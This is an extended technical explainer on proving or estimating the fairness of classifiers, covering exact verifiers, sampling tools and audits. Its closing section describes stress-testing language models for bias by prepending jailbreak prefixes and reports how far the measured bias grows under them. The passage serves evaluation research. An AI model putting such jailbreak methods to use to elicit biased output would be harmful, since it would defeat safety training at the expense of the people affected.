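A lender could use the conditions to decide which cases to automate and send the rest to a human. *Fairness Invariants* describes Remi, a tool that does something similar without proofs. It uses a sample of pairs to learn rules for where a program discriminates. In a small hiring program, Remi sampled 30,000 applicants and found 2,250 whose outcome changed with their ethnicity and the college rank that depends on it. It learned 97 rules from them, and using those rules to block or correct decisions eliminated all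 but two of the 2,250 cases. Remi also works on neural networks, where it removed 40% to 70% of the discriminatory decisions. But its rules can miss a region that the sample didn't reach, so an applicant may still face discrimination even if no rule applies to them.

### Why one forest scored 0.3% and 34.8%

The percentage of inputs that could suffer discrimination can depend heavily on which inputs are counted. Calzavara and colleagues trained a forest of five trees, each with a depth of at most five, on the census data. At most 0.3% of the people in the test set could suffer discrimination by sex, compared with 34.8% of randomly generated inputs.

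Both figures come from the same forest and the same boxes:

upper bound = (number of inputs inside at least one box) ÷ (number of inputs counted).

The lower figure is based on about 9,000 people, a fifth of the 45,222 census records, who were set aside before training. Roughly 27 of them fall inside a box. The higher figure is based on 100,000 artificial inputs meant to represent the whole input space, of which about 34,800 fall inside a box.

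Each figure is an upper bound because the boxes contain every violation but can also contain false alarms, like the incomes from 40 to 44 in the loan rule. The forest's true figures could be well below 0.3% and 34.8%.

Running the forest twice on all 9,000 people in the test set, once for each sex, would give the exact figure for that set without a verifier. The proofs are useful because they also cover people who are in neither set.

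The gap probably exists because real people occupy a small part of the input space. For example, more than nine in ten people in the census data report no capital gains, while a value drawn uniformly at random from the full range would nearly always be a large gain. A box can therefore cover much of the input space but contain almost no real people.

In all 18 forests that Calzavara and colleagues tested, the upper bound on the violation rate was higher for random inputs than for real records. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite in their neural networks, but they counted actual violations, whereas the forest bounds may be looser in some regions of the input space than in others. Which rate matters depends on whether the claim concerns likely applicants or every possible input.

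### Proving a percentage

Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, also adds up the sizes of the boxes that its interval calculations have settled. Let C be the share of the input space proved free of discriminatory pairs, and F the share in which every input provably belongs to one. The true violation rate v then satisfies

F ≤ v ≤ 1 − C.

The undecided share, 1 − C − F, is the gap between the two bounds.

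Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and sex. Each of the 30 combinations of score and experience has a female and a male version. The network hires anyone whose output is above zero. Over the whole input space, the calculated output range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so the tool can't determine from them whether the network is fair.

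It therefore splits the space by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men, so the network hires everyone. This settles 12 of the 30 combinations, or 40%. A further split settles the six combinations with a score of 3, which brings C to 60%. At this point, the violation rate could be anything from 0% to 40%. Trying all 30 combinations by hand gives six violations, or 20%. In all six, the network hires the woman and rejects the man.

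The next table shows the results for the 32 networks. Each network took at most about eight minutes. The ranges show the lowest and highest values in each group.

| Data and protected attribute | Networks | Proved free of pairs | Proved to belong to pairs | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 83.7–96.4% | 0% | 3.6–16.3% |
| German credit, age | 5 | 32.7–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67.3% |
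| Census income, sex | 12 | 19.1–91.1% | 0% | 8.9–80.9% |
| Reoffending, race | 7 | 97.3–98.2% | 1.8–2.7% | 0% |

The tool decided the whole input space for the reoffending networks, which have only six input features, so their violation rates are known exactly. For the worst census network, it showed only that the violation rate is between 0% and 80.9%. Testing a few hundred random inputs would give a narrower range, though with some probability of error.

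Much of the undecided share comes from how FairQuant decides when to stop splitting. Once it has halved the input space 15 times to reach a box, it tries a few random inputs there and stops splitting if it finds a discriminatory pair. The whole box then counts as undecided, even if that pair is the only one in it. Kim and colleagues note that allowing more splits would improve the bounds, and the tool had time left within its 30-minute limit. FairQuant is already much more precise than adding up Fairify's answers for separate boxes. For one German credit network, it proves 58.4% of the input space free of discriminatory pairs, compared with 3.0% for Fairify.

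A high percentage can also come from a classifier that barely distinguishes good risks from bad ones. The two German credit networks with more than 99% of the input space proved free of discriminatory pairs had accuracies of 69.3% and 70.7%. Approving everyone would be about as accurate, because 70% of people in that dataset are good risks. The other three networks were more accurate, at 72.7% to 75.3%, but a much smaller share of their input space was proved free of such pairs.

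### Percentages for tree ensembles

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, developed BoxQTE, a tool that calculates such percentages for random forests and similar models. Each path through a tree corresponds to a box of inputs. Choosing one path from every tree and taking the overlap of their boxes gives a smaller box in which every input gets the same decision. Their example loan classifier has three trees with three, four and two paths, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways to choose.

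BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find two boxes with opposite decisions that contain a matching pair of inputs, then computes the whole region of violations between them. Using the solver avoids having to compare every combination. The tool's lower and upper bounds are valid whenever the user stops it.

Zhao and colleagues object that methods like FairQuant give only a lower bound on the fair share. The objection is mostly right in practice. FairQuant's F does give an upper bound, 1 − F, but F was 0% for all 25 of the bank, credit and census networks, so that bound was 100%. In tests on five datasets, BoxQTE was faster and more effective than a version of the refinement method that Zhao and colleagues had adapted to trees.

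BoxQTE can also check a broader property that allows small differences in the unprotected features. Like Dwork's definition, this would rule out hard cutoffs, so the property includes a confidence threshold κ. It requires f(x) = f(x′) whenever

- each unprotected feature differs by at most a chosen tolerance εᵢ,
- the protected attributes differ, and
- the classifier's confidence in its decision about x is above κ.

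Zhao and colleagues argue that this reflects practice, since organizations often don't act on low-confidence predictions. But the threshold excludes loan applicants near the decision boundary, where changing a protected attribute is most likely to change the outcome. If a lender does act on low-confidence predictions, its classifier could score well on this property while discriminating against many borderline applicants.

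## Proving group fairness for an assumed population

To check a group property, a verifier needs a population model as well as the classifier, because approval rates also depend on who applies.

The loan rule can pass or fail depending on that model. Suppose the lower approval rate must be at least 0.8 times the higher one, a common threshold.

| Population | Approved, sex 0 | Approved, sex 1 | Ratio | At least 0.8? |
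|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes spread evenly from 0 to 99 | 50% | 55% | 0.91 | yes |
| Incomes spread evenly from 40 to 54 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.50 | no |

Sex determines the outcome at the same five incomes in both populations, but 5% of applicants have those incomes in the first population and a third have them in the second.

Only classifiers that make the same decision about everyone satisfy demographic parity for every population. Any other classifier approves some possible applicant of one sex and refuses some possible applicant of the other. In a population where everyone of the first sex matches the approved applicant and everyone of the other sex matches the refused one, the approval rates are 100% and 0%. This is true even of classifiers that ignore sex, so a certificate of group fairness means little unless the population is specified.

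### FairSquare

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues built a tool that proves or refutes such claims, which they present in *FairSquare* (2017). The user supplies two programs. One is the classifier, and the other is the population model, written as a program that generates random applicants. (*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, already used this set-up.)

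In their main example, the population program draws three numbers for each applicant from normal distributions:

- an ethnicity score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10
- a college rank, with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, where a lower number is better
- years of experience, with mean 10 and standard deviation 5.

Applicants with an ethnicity score above 10 belong to a protected minority, and the program adds 5 to their college rank. The classifier does not use the ethnicity score and hires anyone from a top-five college, as well as anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. The property to prove is that the minority's hiring rate is more than 0.9 times the rate for everyone else.

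The set of all draws that lead to a hired majority applicant is a region in three-dimensional space. The probability of such a draw is the region's volume, with each part weighted by how likely the population program is to generate it. There is often no formula for the weighted volume of an irregular region, but a box is easy, because the draws are independent:

P(box) = product over all features i of [Fᵢ(uᵢ) − Fᵢ(lᵢ)],

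where lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits for feature i, and Fᵢ(t) is the probability that the feature is at most t. FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes:

1. It translates both programs into logical constraints.
2. It asks an SMT solver for a box that lies entirely inside the region.
3. It adds the box's probability to a lower bound and tells the solver to avoid that box from then on.
4. It does the same for the outside of the region, which gives an upper bound.
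5. It combines the bounds for the separate probabilities into bounds on the ratio, and stops when both are on the same side of the threshold.

Here are six boxes that a solver might find for majority applicants.

| College rank | Years of experience | Decision | Share of majority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | more than 5 | hired | 5.6% |
| 10 to 15 | more than 10 | hired | 4.6% |
| 15 to 20 | more than 15 | hired | 2.4% |
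| above 20 | up to 15 | refused | 58.2% |
| 15 to 20 | up to 10 | refused | 7.5% |
| 10 to 15 | up to 5 | refused | 1.5% |

The hired boxes show that the classifier hires at least 12.6% of majority applicants, and the refused boxes show that it hires at most 33%. For minority applicants, the same boxes give a range of 5.6% to 24%. The ratio of the minority rate to the majority rate could then be anything from 0.17 to 1.9, so FairSquare has to keep adding boxes. The true rates are about 18.6% for the majority and 9.0% for the minority, a ratio of 0.48. FairSquare proves the classifier unfair once its upper bound on the ratio falls below 0.9.

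A solver with no guidance might return tiny boxes, or boxes in places where the population program rarely generates anyone. FairSquare approximates each bell curve by a few flat steps, which the solver can handle, and uses them to request boxes with a high probability. It then enlarges each box as far as possible. The approximation affects only the speed, because the tool calculates the final probabilities from the original curves.

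FairSquare is sound, and its bounds converge to the exact values. But it can run forever if the ratio exactly equals the threshold, because the bounds approach the threshold from both sides without proving or disproving fairness.

Albarghouthi and colleagues repair the hiring program by multiplying years of experience by five before subtracting the college rank. FairSquare then proves that the ratio of the minority hiring rate to the majority hiring rate exceeds 0.9. The true ratio is about 0.95, but the repaired program hires 87% of majority applicants instead of 19%, because the cutoff is still −5. If the employer raised the cutoff to hire 19% of majority applicants again, the ratio would be about 0.72, so about half of the improvement comes from hiring a much larger share of applicants.

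### Thirteen classifiers in three populations

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the tool's tests, examines small classifiers that predict high or low incomes from the census data. The researchers imagined an employer using these predictions to set salaries, and required that women get the high salary at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. They trained 11 classifiers, made modified versions of two of them to favor women, and checked all 13 against three population models, limiting each main calculation to 15 minutes.

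| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features independent | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Features linked by a Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| The same network with one more constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which features depend on which, together with the probabilities for each feature given the ones it depends on. Six classifiers certified as fair for the first population were unfair in the second. Three of these are decision trees that do not use the applicant's sex, so their unfairness comes from other features linked to sex in that population.

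When the features are independent, fairness is guaranteed only for programs that ignore sex. In the narrow population from 40 to 54, income is independent of sex, but the loan rule's ratio is 0.5. Albarghouthi and colleagues omit this condition when they call the first population a trivial case in which independent features make every program fair.

Five classifiers passed for all three populations. Three of them classified only 65%, 67% and 71% of the training data correctly, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone. The other two, which had been modified, classified 76% and 78% correctly, compared with 79% for the originals. One changes a low-salary prediction for a woman to a high one with 15% probability, and the other moves the cutoff in women's favor. Both changes achieve group fairness by making the decision depend on sex, which violates the narrow form of individual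 fairness.

All the undecided problems involve one of the two largest support vector machines or the largest neural network, which has three inputs and two hidden neurons. A decision tree's regions are already boxes, provided the population model doesn't compare features with each other. The other classifiers have slanted boundaries, and filling the space beside a slanted boundary takes many boxes.

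This effort makes the result certain. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, whose tool VeriFair relies on sampling, acknowledge in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory because FairSquare never gives a wrong answer.

### Justicia and stochastic satisfiability

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) avoids computing volumes by turning every feature into yes-or-no variables. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. In stochastic satisfiability, some variables are random, with known probabilities, and the solver calculates how likely the formula is to be true. If the formula describes approval, this probability is the approval rate.

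Their example is a decision tree for health insurance. Applicants with a fitness score of at least 0.61 need an income of at least 0.29, on a scale where most incomes are between 0 and 1. Everyone else needs an income of at least 0.69. With F for the fitness condition, I for the lower income condition and J for the higher one, the tree approves an applicant when

(not F, or I) and (F, or J).

The approval rate is therefore P(F) × P(I) + (1 − P(F)) × P(J), if fitness and income are independent. The tree doesn't use age, but older applicants in this population tend to be richer and less fit.

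| Probabilities taken from | P(F) | P(I) | P(J) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| applicants under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| applicants aged 40 or over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

(Ghosh and colleagues give 0.18 for the last figure, probably because they didn't round the probabilities first.) A verifier that uses the first row for both age groups reports equal rates and a ratio of 1. With separate probabilities for each group, the ratio is about 0.26.

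Justicia can also handle several protected attributes at once. Two sexes, five races and four age bands make 40 groups, and the simplest method solves one problem for each. A faster method lets the solver choose the protected values, so it needs only two problems, one to find the group with the highest approval rate and one to find the group with the highest refusal rate. In its basic form, however, it uses the same feature probabilities for every group, so it would find no difference between the ages for the insurance tree.

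### Correlated features

Separate probabilities for each group are not always enough, because features can be correlated within a group. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a steady job and savings. Half of the applicants of each sex have a job, and half have savings. Among applicants of sex 1, everyone with a job also has savings, so the lender approves 50%. Among applicants of sex 0, nobody has both, so the lender approves nobody. A verifier that treats the two features as independent calculates an approval rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for each sex and certifies that the ratio of the two rates is 1, when the true ratio is 0.

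*Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) describes FVGM, a verifier that represents correlations with a Bayesian network. FVGM works only for linear classifiers, such as scorecards.

One of their examples has four yes-or-no features. P is protected, and the classifier approves when P + Q + R − S ≥ 2. The probabilities of "yes" are 0.4 for Q, 0.5 for R and 0.3 for S. The verifier deals with one feature at a time and keeps track of the points still needed:

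- With P = 1, an applicant needs one more point from Q + R − S.
- If Q = 1, the applicant passes unless R = 0 and S = 1, so the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.
- If Q = 0, the applicant passes only if R = 1 and S = 0, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

The approval rate for P = 1 is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55. For P = 0 it is 0.14, because the applicant needs Q = 1, R = 1 and S = 0. Now suppose Q depends on P, so that Q = 1 with probability 0.6 when P = 1 and 0.3 when P = 0. The rates become 0.65 and 0.11, and the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

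Different combinations of answers often leave the same number of points to find, so the verifier stores each result and reuses it. This makes long scorecards manageable when the point values are small whole numbers, as in the subset-sum problem. Reusing results doesn't help with the correlated features in the Bayesian network, because their probabilities depend on earlier answers as well as on the points. The verifier has to try every combination of their values, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of correlated features.

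Ghosh and colleagues tested the accuracy of four verifiers on artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer. For support vector machines with five features, the true ratio averaged 0.089. FVGM calculated 0.094, while Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair all gave at least 0.233. The researchers attribute the larger errors to those three tools ignoring correlations.

That explanation is only partly fair to the other tools. The artificial features were independent within each group, so the most important correlation was probably between the features and the protected attribute. Justicia can represent that correlation with separate probabilities for each group, and Albarghouthi and colleagues had already run FairSquare with Bayesian networks. The test mainly shows how inaccurate a verifier's answer can be when its population model is wrong, even if its proof is correct.

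FVGM is also much faster. It solved all 100 problems based on five real datasets, while Justicia ran out of time on about 20 and FairSquare solved at most five. But FVGM's answer is exact only for a simplified classifier, because it sorts continuous features into at most ten bins and rounds the weights to whole numbers. The original classifier may decide some cases differently, so the result is an accurate estimate for the original but not a proof.

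Ghosh and colleagues used FVGM to check two methods that adjust training data to reduce discrimination. Both methods improved the ratio between the sexes on the census data but made it worse on the German credit data.

### Branch and bound

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, return to boxes and exact guarantees, but without the SMT solver. Their tool, PV, starts with one box that contains every possible input and repeats these steps:

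1. It picks the undecided boxes with the highest probability under the population model.
2. For each one, it calculates bounds on the network's output.
3. If the network approves everyone in a box, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the approval rate. If the network refuses everyone, it subtracts the probability from the upper bound.
4. It splits the remaining boxes in two.

For the loan rule, with incomes spread evenly from 40 to 54, three rounds of splitting are enough. The first round splits the incomes into 40 to 47 and 48 to 54. The rule refuses everyone of sex 0 in the lower range and approves everyone of sex 1 in the upper range, so part of each group's approval rate is known after this round.

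| Rounds of splitting | Approval rate, sex 0 | Approval rate, sex 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100% | 0–100% | unknown |
| 1 | 0–46.7% | 46.7–100% | 0–1 |
| 2 | 20–46.7% | 46.7–73.3% | 0.27–1 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 60–73.3% | 0.45–0.56 |

After the third round the ratio is certainly below 0.8, which proves the rule unfair for this population. The tool can stop there, even though it hasn't determined what happens to applicants of sex 1 with incomes of 44 and 45.

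Splitting a box and bounding the output take much less computation than a call to an SMT solver, and PV can process many boxes at the same time. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound. With suitable splitting rules, it is also complete, except in borderline cases such as a ratio exactly equal to the threshold. They don't account for rounding errors in the probabilities, but they say the method could be extended to do so.

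A comparison of PV and FairSquare used the three neural networks from FairSquare's own tests, with two fairness properties and three populations. Within 15 minutes, PV solved four more of these problems than FairSquare. On the problems that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17 seconds, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657 seconds. But these networks have only two or three inputs and a single layer of one or two neurons, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either tool would perform on networks that a bank might use.

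Boetius and colleagues therefore made a harder set of problems from newer US census data, with a Bayesian network as the population model. The neural networks have ten neurons and one to eight input features. PV finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven features, but did not finish within the one-hour limit with eight. Eight features give 2.4 billion possible inputs, compared with 38,000 for four. With up to three features, trying every input was faster than PV.

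The number of neurons mattered much less. With four features, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones. Kim and colleagues' results for discriminatory pairs showed a similar pattern. But the larger networks were no more accurate on these data, so their decision boundaries may have been as simple as those of the small ones. In their 2026 survey, Vidal and Ferry still describe scalability as an important challenge for such methods.

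### When the population model is wrong

In the hiring example, years of experience follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, so about 2% of applicants have negative years of experience. More realistic models usually come from past data, as in both sets of census tests. Future applicants may differ from past ones, especially if a new product or advertising campaign attracts different people.

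A certificate with some margin can survive a small error in the model. Let a be the lower approval rate and b the higher one. Suppose that replacing at most a share δ of each group would turn the assumed population into the real one. Each approval rate can then change by at most δ, so the ratio is at least

(a − δ) ÷ (b + δ).

For the loan rule with incomes from 0 to 99, a is 0.50 and b is 0.55, so the ratio is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.8 if δ is at most about 3.3%. Switching to the population with incomes from 40 to 54 replaces 85% of the applicants, far more than this certificate covers.

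The bound is based on the worst case for who the replacements are, so a certificate will often remain valid under larger changes than the bound allows. The bound is also hard to use when there are many features, because estimating δ then takes a lot of data. Once the classifier is in use, a lender that records applicants' sex can compare approval rates directly, without a population model.

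## Sampling that gives a guarantee with high probability

Exact verifiers calculate approval rates from the classifier's structure, which becomes slow when there are many features. It is faster to draw applicants from the population model, run the classifier on each one and count the approvals, as Themis does. The count only gives an estimate of the approval rate, but a tester can limit the chance that the estimate leads to the wrong verdict. VeriFair, the sampling tool from Bastani and colleagues, limits this chance. They call the result verification, although VeriFair runs the classifier without analyzing its structure.

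The user chooses an error probability Δ, and VeriFair guarantees that

Pr[the verdict is correct] ≥ 1 − Δ.

The probability in the guarantee comes from the random draws. A given classifier is either fair or unfair for the population, and Δ limits how often VeriFair would return the wrong answer over many repeated runs.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Suppose a tester decides in advance to draw n applicants. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the probability δ that the observed approval rate differs from the true rate by more than ε:

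δ ≤ 2e^(−2nε²), so n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) draws are enough.

For a margin of one percentage point and an error probability of 0.05, n is 3.69 ÷ 0.0002, or about 18,400 draws. For the same margin and an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it is about 119,000. The error probability is 500 million times smaller, but the sample is only 6.4 times larger, because n depends on the logarithm of δ. But as with Themis, making the margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many draws.

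The formula is conservative, since the normal approximation that Themis uses would require at most 9,604 draws in the first case. But Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for every sample size, even when every decision in the sample is the same.

### Checking more than once

The tester rarely knows in advance what margin is necessary. If the lower approval rate must be at least 0.8 times the higher one, a rough estimate is enough to reject a classifier whose ratio is 0.5, but rejecting one whose ratio is 0.79 requires a very precise estimate. The natural approach is to keep sampling until the interval is clearly on one side of the threshold.

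Repeated checking makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, because every check is another chance to be wrong. Two checks that each have a 5% error probability can have a combined error probability of up to 10%. If a tester checks a 95% interval for a normally distributed average at ten evenly spaced points, it misses the true value at least once about 19% of the time. With 100 checks this rises to about 37%, and with no limit on the number of checks a miss is eventually certain. A tester who stops at the first clear verdict may well stop at one of these misses.

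An interval that allows for this must be wider. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) defines a sequence of intervals C₁, C₂, … as anytime-valid if

Pr[the true value is in Cₙ for every n] ≥ 1 − α.

The 5% then covers the whole sequence, so the tester can stop at any point. VeriFair uses a bound with the same purpose. After n draws, its margin is

ε(δ, n) = √{[0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)] ÷ n}.

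The first term in the square brackets accounts for the repeated checks. It grows slowly, from about 2.6 after a thousand draws to 3.0 after a million. The table compares how many draws each bound needs.

| Margin | Error probability | Sample size fixed in advance | Free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.05 | 18,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 point | 10⁻¹⁰ | 119,000 | 175,000 |
| 0.1 point | 0.05 | 1.8 million | 6.5 million |
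| 0.1 point | 10⁻¹⁰ | 11.9 million | 17.7 million |

### The stopping rule

To check the ratio of two approval rates, VeriFair repeats these steps:

1. It draws an applicant from each group and runs the classifier on both.
2. It updates the two approval rates and their margins, giving each rate half of the permitted error probability.
3. It combines them into a range for the ratio.
4. It answers "fair" if the whole range is at or above the threshold and "unfair" if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, it draws again.

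For the loan rule, the number of draws depends mostly on how far the ratio is from the threshold. The counts below assume the observed rates equal the true rates, so actual runs would vary somewhat.

| Incomes | True ratio | Threshold | Verdict | Draws per sex, Δ = 0.05 | Draws per sex, Δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 54 | 0.50 | 0.8 | unfair | 500 | 1,400 |
| 0 to 99 | 0.91 | 0.8 | fair | 7,400 | 20,000 |
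| 0 to 99 | 0.91 | 0.9 | fair | 1.0 million | 2.6 million |

If the ratio exactly equals the threshold, VeriFair never stops, and neither does FairSquare.

### Speed and size

Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair on FairSquare's 39 problems, which combine 13 small classifiers with three populations. They set Δ to 10⁻¹⁰ and allowed 15 minutes per problem. VeriFair solved all 39, the slowest in 190 seconds, while FairSquare ran out of time on four. VeriFair was faster on 30 problems and FairSquare on nine, eight of which used the population with independent features, the easiest for FairSquare. VeriFair did worst relative to FairSquare on a decision tree, which took VeriFair 120 seconds and FairSquare four seconds. Rewriting that problem in a faster programming language cut VeriFair's time to 0.4 seconds. This doesn't help FairSquare, which translates the program into constraints instead of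 running it.

The largest neural network in FairSquare's tests has 37 parameters, counting the population model. Bastani and colleagues also tested VeriFair on a network that recognizes sketches of dogs and a second network that generates the sketches. The two networks together have about 16 million parameters. The property required the recognizer to identify dogs drawn outside the United States at a rate at least 0.85 times the rate for American drawings. VeriFair needed 28,000 sketches and about ten minutes at Δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

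This is a large jump in size, but the problem was easy for sampling. The true ratio is about 0.59, far below the threshold of 0.85, so a rough estimate was enough to show that the network is unfair. When Bastani and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not reached an answer after 96 hours. The result also applies only to sketches from the generator, which may differ from those that people draw.

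A tiny Δ doesn't protect against a wrong population model. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, VeriFair's ratios were far from the true values for this reason. Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive, which removes the need for a population model. But an unfair classifier would then already be in use while VeriFair collected the evidence against it.

### What no sample can rule out

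Sampling can estimate group fairness, which depends on averages, but it cannot prove that a classifier has no discriminatory pairs, because that is a claim about every input. VeriFair can therefore check only a weaker claim, for example that changing an applicant's sex leaves the decision unchanged for at least a share 1 − c of the population. With c = 0.1 and incomes from 0 to 99, it would certify the loan rule even though the rule discriminates at 5% of incomes.

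Setting c to 0 doesn't prove that no pair exists. If none exists, the estimated share is exactly 1, but the margin around it is never zero, so the lower end of the range never reaches 1 and VeriFair keeps sampling forever. Even with c = 0.001 and an error probability of 0.05, VeriFair needs about 6.5 million draws without a violation. The 3/n rule needs only about 3,000 such draws, provided the tester fixes that number in advance. VeriFair needs more because its bound allows for the greatest variability a rate could have.

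As with Themis, only running every input in the domain would exclude the last possible pair.

### Is it verification?

The argument for calling VeriFair verification is that it checks a formally specified property and has a proved limit on the probability of a wrong answer, which Bastani and colleagues call probabilistic soundness. If that limit is 10⁻¹⁰, a software bug is probably a greater risk than an unlucky sample, and exact verifiers have bugs too. The term also has precedent, because researchers in program verification have used statistical tests to check probabilistic properties since the early 2000s.

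On the other side, Chen and colleagues' survey counts any method that executes the code as testing. A deeper objection is that VeriFair's theorem is about the sampling procedure and would be the same for any classifier, whereas an exact proof shows why the property holds for a particular classifier, in steps that someone else can check. A regulator who receives VeriFair's certificate has to trust that the draws were independent and that nobody reran the tool until it gave the desired answer.

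Calling this "verification" seems reasonable for group fairness, because the property is itself a statement about probabilities and the remaining uncertainty is small and quantified. The term is misleading for discriminatory pairs, because a reader would take "verified" to mean that none exist.

### Certificates from a held-out test set

A regulator may have no population model, only a file of real cases. Segal, Adi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, show how large that file must be. Suppose the classifier's error rates differ between groups by at most g in the test data, and the permitted gap is ε. With G groups and Y possible labels, the regulator can certify the classifier with error probability δ if every group has at least

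m = 2 ÷ (ε − g)² × ln(2GY/δ)

cases. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If each group's measured rate is within (ε − g)/2 of its true rate, the true gap can exceed the measured one by at most ε − g, which keeps it within the limit.

One example from Segal and colleagues has 100 groups, a measured gap of 0.05, a permitted gap of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.2. With two labels, the formula gives about 6,100 cases per group, while their slightly different version gives 6,800. They consider this close to the size of existing training sets, but 100 groups would need more than 600,000 labeled cases in total.

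Small groups were the main obstacle in their experiments. They trained classifiers on six datasets and required error rates to differ by less than five points, with an error probability of 0.05. Two classifiers passed, one had too large a gap, and three failed only because they had too little test data. One of those three predicts gender from photographs of faces, and its measured gap was 1.2 points. Passing would have required about 7,000 test photographs per group, but the smaller group had only about 2,300.

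The test data must stay secret, since a developer who knows them could build a classifier that behaves fairly only on those cases. Segal and colleagues also tried public photographs with random rotations, crops and noise. This approach assumes that unfairness will still be detectable on the altered photographs, and the researchers couldn't determine where to set the pass mark. Even with secret data, a developer who submits 20 versions to get one pass has had 20 chances of a lucky result, which is the same problem as with repeated checks.

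The design also uses cryptography to tie the certificate to one model. The regulator tests the model without seeing it and signs a digital fingerprint of it. A customer can then confirm that the bank's decision came from the certified model.

### Audits that continue while the classifier is in use

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed anytime-valid tests for monitoring a classifier as decisions come in. In these tests, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the classifier is fair. If the claim is true, the bets don't favor the gambler, so the chance of the balance ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The auditor can check the balance after every decision and reject the claim once the balance reaches 20 dollars. The method also allows the classifier or the population to change during the audit.

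Some audits that stop early lack this guarantee. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) compare how well the hypotheses "fair" and "unfair" fit the decisions seen so far, and stop when one fits much better than the other. They don't claim exact error probabilities for their stopping limits, and their verdict applies only to a fixed pool of cases. The audit often reached no verdict within a realistic number of queries when a classifier's gap was close to the permitted limit.

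Choosing queries carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, keep a set of simpler models that agree with the answers so far and use it to bound the fairness measure. On a dataset of online comments, their tool reached an error of 0.02 with 144 queries to a language model, while random sampling within groups needed 5,956.

### Bias certificates for language models

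Exact verifiers need a model's weights, and their bounds become too loose to be useful on models the size of a large language model. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, therefore certify such models by sampling. Their tool, LLMCert-B, works as follows:

1. It starts with a fixed set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group, such as a request to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman.
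2. It draws a random prefix and adds it to the start of every prompt in the set.
3. It collects the model's responses, and a separate program decides whether they show bias.
4. It repeats this for 50 prefixes and calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

The prefixes come from one of three distributions: random strings of text, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts people wrote to get around a model's safety training), or jailbreaks with random noise added to their representation inside the model. The last kind requires access to the model's internals.

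The table shows results for 250 sentences about professions. Each range is the average of 250 certificates, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Certified range, random text | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
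| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

Even if all 50 sampled responses are unbiased, the range for the true share of unbiased responses is still 93% to 100%. It would take more samples to tell a model that is biased 5% of the time from one that is never biased.

Each certificate covers one set of prompts, such as one sentence about one profession, with prefixes from one distribution. It doesn't extend to other sentences, to the questions that ordinary users ask, or to tasks such as judging a loan application. As with population models, the choice of distribution can decide the result. For example, Mistral 7B looks almost unbiased when the prefixes are random text and heavily biased when they are jailbreaks. The certificates also describe average behavior, so they don't bound the bias an attacker could elicit with the worst prefix.

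The 95% doesn't account for mistakes by the program that detects bias. For the sentences about professions, that program agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases, so the interval only bounds how often the program finds no bias. A refusal to answer can also count as unbiased. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses human-labeled examples to address imperfect judges of this kind. Its certificates are relative to those examples and inherit any bias in the labels, and the paper warns against relying on them alone when the stakes are high.

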